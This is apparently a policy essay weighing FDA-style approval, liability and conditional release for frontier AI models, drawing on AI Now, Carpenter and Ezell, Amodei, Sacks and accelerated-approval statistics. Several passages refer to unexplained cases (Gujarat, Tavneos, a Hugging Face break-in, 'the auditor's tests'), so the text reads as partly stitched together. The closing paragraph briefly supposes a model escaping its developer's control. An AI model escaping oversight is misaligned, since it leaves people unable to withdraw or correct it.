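Under an approval system, a model would stay off the market until a regulator had judged the evidence good enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate committee for something similar in 2023, a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most powerful systems. He also asked for independent audits.

Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* makes its case with the example of Clark Stanley, who sold a "snake oil" liniment. In 1916, officials tested it under a 1906 food and drug law, found that it was mostly mineral oil, and fined him $20. Buyers couldn't have found this out themselves, and the essay argues that today's most advanced AI is at a similar stage.

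The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. But it argues that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale, because the company needs the regulator's approval. Recalling a product that people already use is much harder, and large technology companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business.

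Its other main argument is that drug companies had little reason to find out how their products worked until they needed evidence for approval, and that AI developers are in a similar position today. A regulator that refused to accept untested measures would give developers a strong reason to compare their safety scores with later harm.

AI Now also wants regulators to ask whether AI products work, since they can't weigh a product's risks without knowing its benefits. This is reasonable for a program that reads X-rays, but much harder for a general-purpose model, whose developer may make few specific, testable claims. AI Now accepts this, and thinks FDA-style rules suit particular applications better than the underlying models. For the models, it suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which tries to control risks to a whole system.

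Doctors and insurers also provide a second check on drugs, because they can refuse one that the regulator has approved. Medicare's refusal to pay for Aduhelm outside approved studies limited its use more than anything the FDA did. Customers of AI companies have no comparable adviser or payer to protect them from a bad product.

### Does the drug model fit AI?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, doubts that the agency's methods would transfer easily to AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory tests combined with a veto that depends on the results. Companies run the tests properly because they need approval, and the results let the regulator use its veto sensibly.

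This works for drugs partly because a drug is a fixed molecule with an identifiable maker, and partly because regulators know most of what can go wrong. Liver damage, for example, is a familiar side effect that doctors can measure, and a large enough trial will show roughly how common it is.

Advanced AI lacks several of these features. Developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product that needs separate approval. The company that deploys a model may not be the one that built it, and may know too little about it to test it. The worst harms may be ones that nobody has imagined, so nobody can estimate their probability. An AI model can also be dangerous before release because someone could steal it, whereas a failed drug usually goes unused.

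Supervision would also take many people. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. By comparison, only a few hundred people evaluate advanced AI.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out an FDA for AI. The FDA took decades to develop. Its 1906 law let officials act only against products already on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could likewise start with reporting rules and learn from them. The weakness of this plan, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough.

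Some of their doubts have weakened since 2024. A handful of companies build the leading models, and the European Commission can now demand the same access to a model that the developer's own staff has. Their most important doubt remains, because regulators still have no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk.

The United States may already have experienced a veto without agreed tests. In July 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that a White House order had created an "FDA for AI" in practice. By its account, export controls had kept Anthropic's Claude Fable from the public for weeks, and OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House. Nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Cato opposes vetting in general, but people who favour it should take this complaint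 seriously, because a company can't prepare good evidence for a standard it hasn't seen, and an official applying an unwritten standard can favour friends.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess their risks and submit to outside testing, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his principles a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

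This November plan goes further than Amodei's June proposal because it also covers training. In June, he wanted compulsory tests for a few severe risks and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. In September, Sacks had taken the view that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

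Some of Sacks's political opponents also distrust the companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei had already mentioned the charge in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September essay calling for a slowdown.

Sacks's question has a reasonable answer on speed. A company that slows down alone may just lose customers to one that doesn't, so it can sincerely want a rule that binds everybody. Anthropic has also held back somewhat without a law. Amodei disclosed a delay in its training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

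The question is much more awkward for audits. A developer doesn't need a law, or its rivals' agreement, to let an evaluator publish without its approval. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI had both privately sought control over publication, according to Reuters's sources.

Whether a law like the one Amodei proposes would shut out competitors depends on its details. It would barely affect start-ups if, like California's, it placed its main duties only on companies with large revenues. Regulatory capture seems more likely when the standards are written, because the leading developers employ so many of the people who understand the tests.

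The order in which Congress enacts the parts of a federal system also matters. OpenAI's own proposal, published in June, included preemption, meaning that federal law would override the states' AI laws. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that OpenAI specified preemption far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the system would need. If Congress passed preemption and left the rest for later, developers could end up with less oversight than they have now. Anthropic's framework would allow preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strict as the state laws they replaced.

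### Disclosure, liability and whistleblowers

Critics of licensing would rather let companies release their products and hold them responsible for the results. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* makes an early case against requiring approval in advance. Carpenter and Ezell cite some libertarian writers who argue that professional duties and lawsuits over harm can keep developers careful. Rules that require disclosure and protect whistleblowers could make those lawsuits easier to win.

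Tavneos is their best example, since a shareholder lawsuit exposed what the FDA had missed. Litigation gives people with a strong interest in the truth the means to look for it without waiting for a regulator to become suspicious.

But the suit was slow, and it was about investors' losses rather than patients' health. The lawyers also had plenty of records to find, partly because drug companies must keep detailed records of their trials. An AI developer that had never saved its failed test runs would have much less to hand over.

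Someone harmed by AI would also have trouble proving which company was responsible. AI Now lists proof of causation as a significant barrier, because a product may combine parts from several firms. Even with proof, compensation for the worst harms might be impossible, since a disaster could cost more than the developer is worth. Liability seems well suited to common injuries that developers can afford to compensate, but it offers much less protection against a rare catastrophe.

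Gujarat is also a warning that disclosure backed by a penalty can fail. Auditors there had to file reports and could lose their licences for lying, but many lied because they were unlikely to be caught.

### Where the positions part

The sharpest disagreement is about whether a model can be released by default. If developers need approval in advance, missing evidence keeps a model off the market, whereas under liability the model goes on sale and the public bears the risk until someone proves harm. Amodei's plan falls in between, because the government would have to find a reason to block training. When the evidence is as weak as it is now, the default will often determine the outcome. The Tavneos case shows that a strict default isn't enough on its own, since the company got its approval by leaving out the bad result.

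People also disagree about how much harm it does to delay a release. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a late model could hold back progress across the whole economy, which would be worse than delaying one medicine. This is plausible for a model that is much better than its predecessors, but much less so for one that arrives three months after a similar model. No one seems to have measured how much past delays harmed the public. The developer's lost revenue is easier to estimate, but it doesn't measure that harm.

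The newsletter also argues that approval favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long waits. The drug industry offers evidence for this, and even AI Now calls the FDA a clear example of how regulation can hinder competition. Training an advanced model already costs so much that few small companies try, so requiring approval for only the most powerful models would probably exclude few more. But a rule that covered every modified version could seriously harm small firms and university laboratories.

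On timing, the evidence favours Amodei's position over both the FDA model and that of the critics of licensing. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a regulator who reviewed only finished products could not have prevented it, and a lawsuit could have come only afterwards.

### Releasing first and confirming later

A possible compromise is conditional release, which lets a developer release a model on incomplete evidence in exchange for a promise to supply the rest. Accelerated approval works this way for drugs, with mixed results.

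The FDA's drug centre granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, according to HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. In May 2022, 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Most of those trials weren't due yet, but 35 approvals had at least one trial past its original completion date, including four with trials five to nearly twelve years late. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13 percent of all 278 approvals, half of them since January 2021.

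Meanwhile, Medicare and Medicaid, the two main US public health insurers, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. A company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might get the drug withdrawn. Follow-up studies also run late outside accelerated approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

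An AI regulator could avoid this by making permission expire. The developer would have, say, 90 days to deliver the promised evidence. If it missed the deadline, it would have to withdraw the model and would lose money. A deadline of several years would be useless, because the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

AI has an advantage over drugs here because evidence from real use builds up quickly. Suppose a developer first releases a model to 1,000 selected users who each give it 100 tasks a day. After 30 days it will have done three million tasks, and few laboratories could run that many realistic tests. If none led to serious harm, the calculation used for the auditor's tests gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a million.

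The figure holds only if somebody would notice every failure, and if the tasks are independent and resemble what the wider public will ask for. The selected users are also unlikely to include criminals, so a month without incidents would provide very little evidence about misuse.

Conditional release also requires that the developer be able to withdraw the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, although customers who depend on it will complain. It can't recall a model whose weights it has published, because anyone may have a copy. Withdrawal also wouldn't undo a cyberattack or help much against a model that had already escaped its developer's control. The regulator would need the evidence about risks like these before release or, for the most dangerous models, before training.
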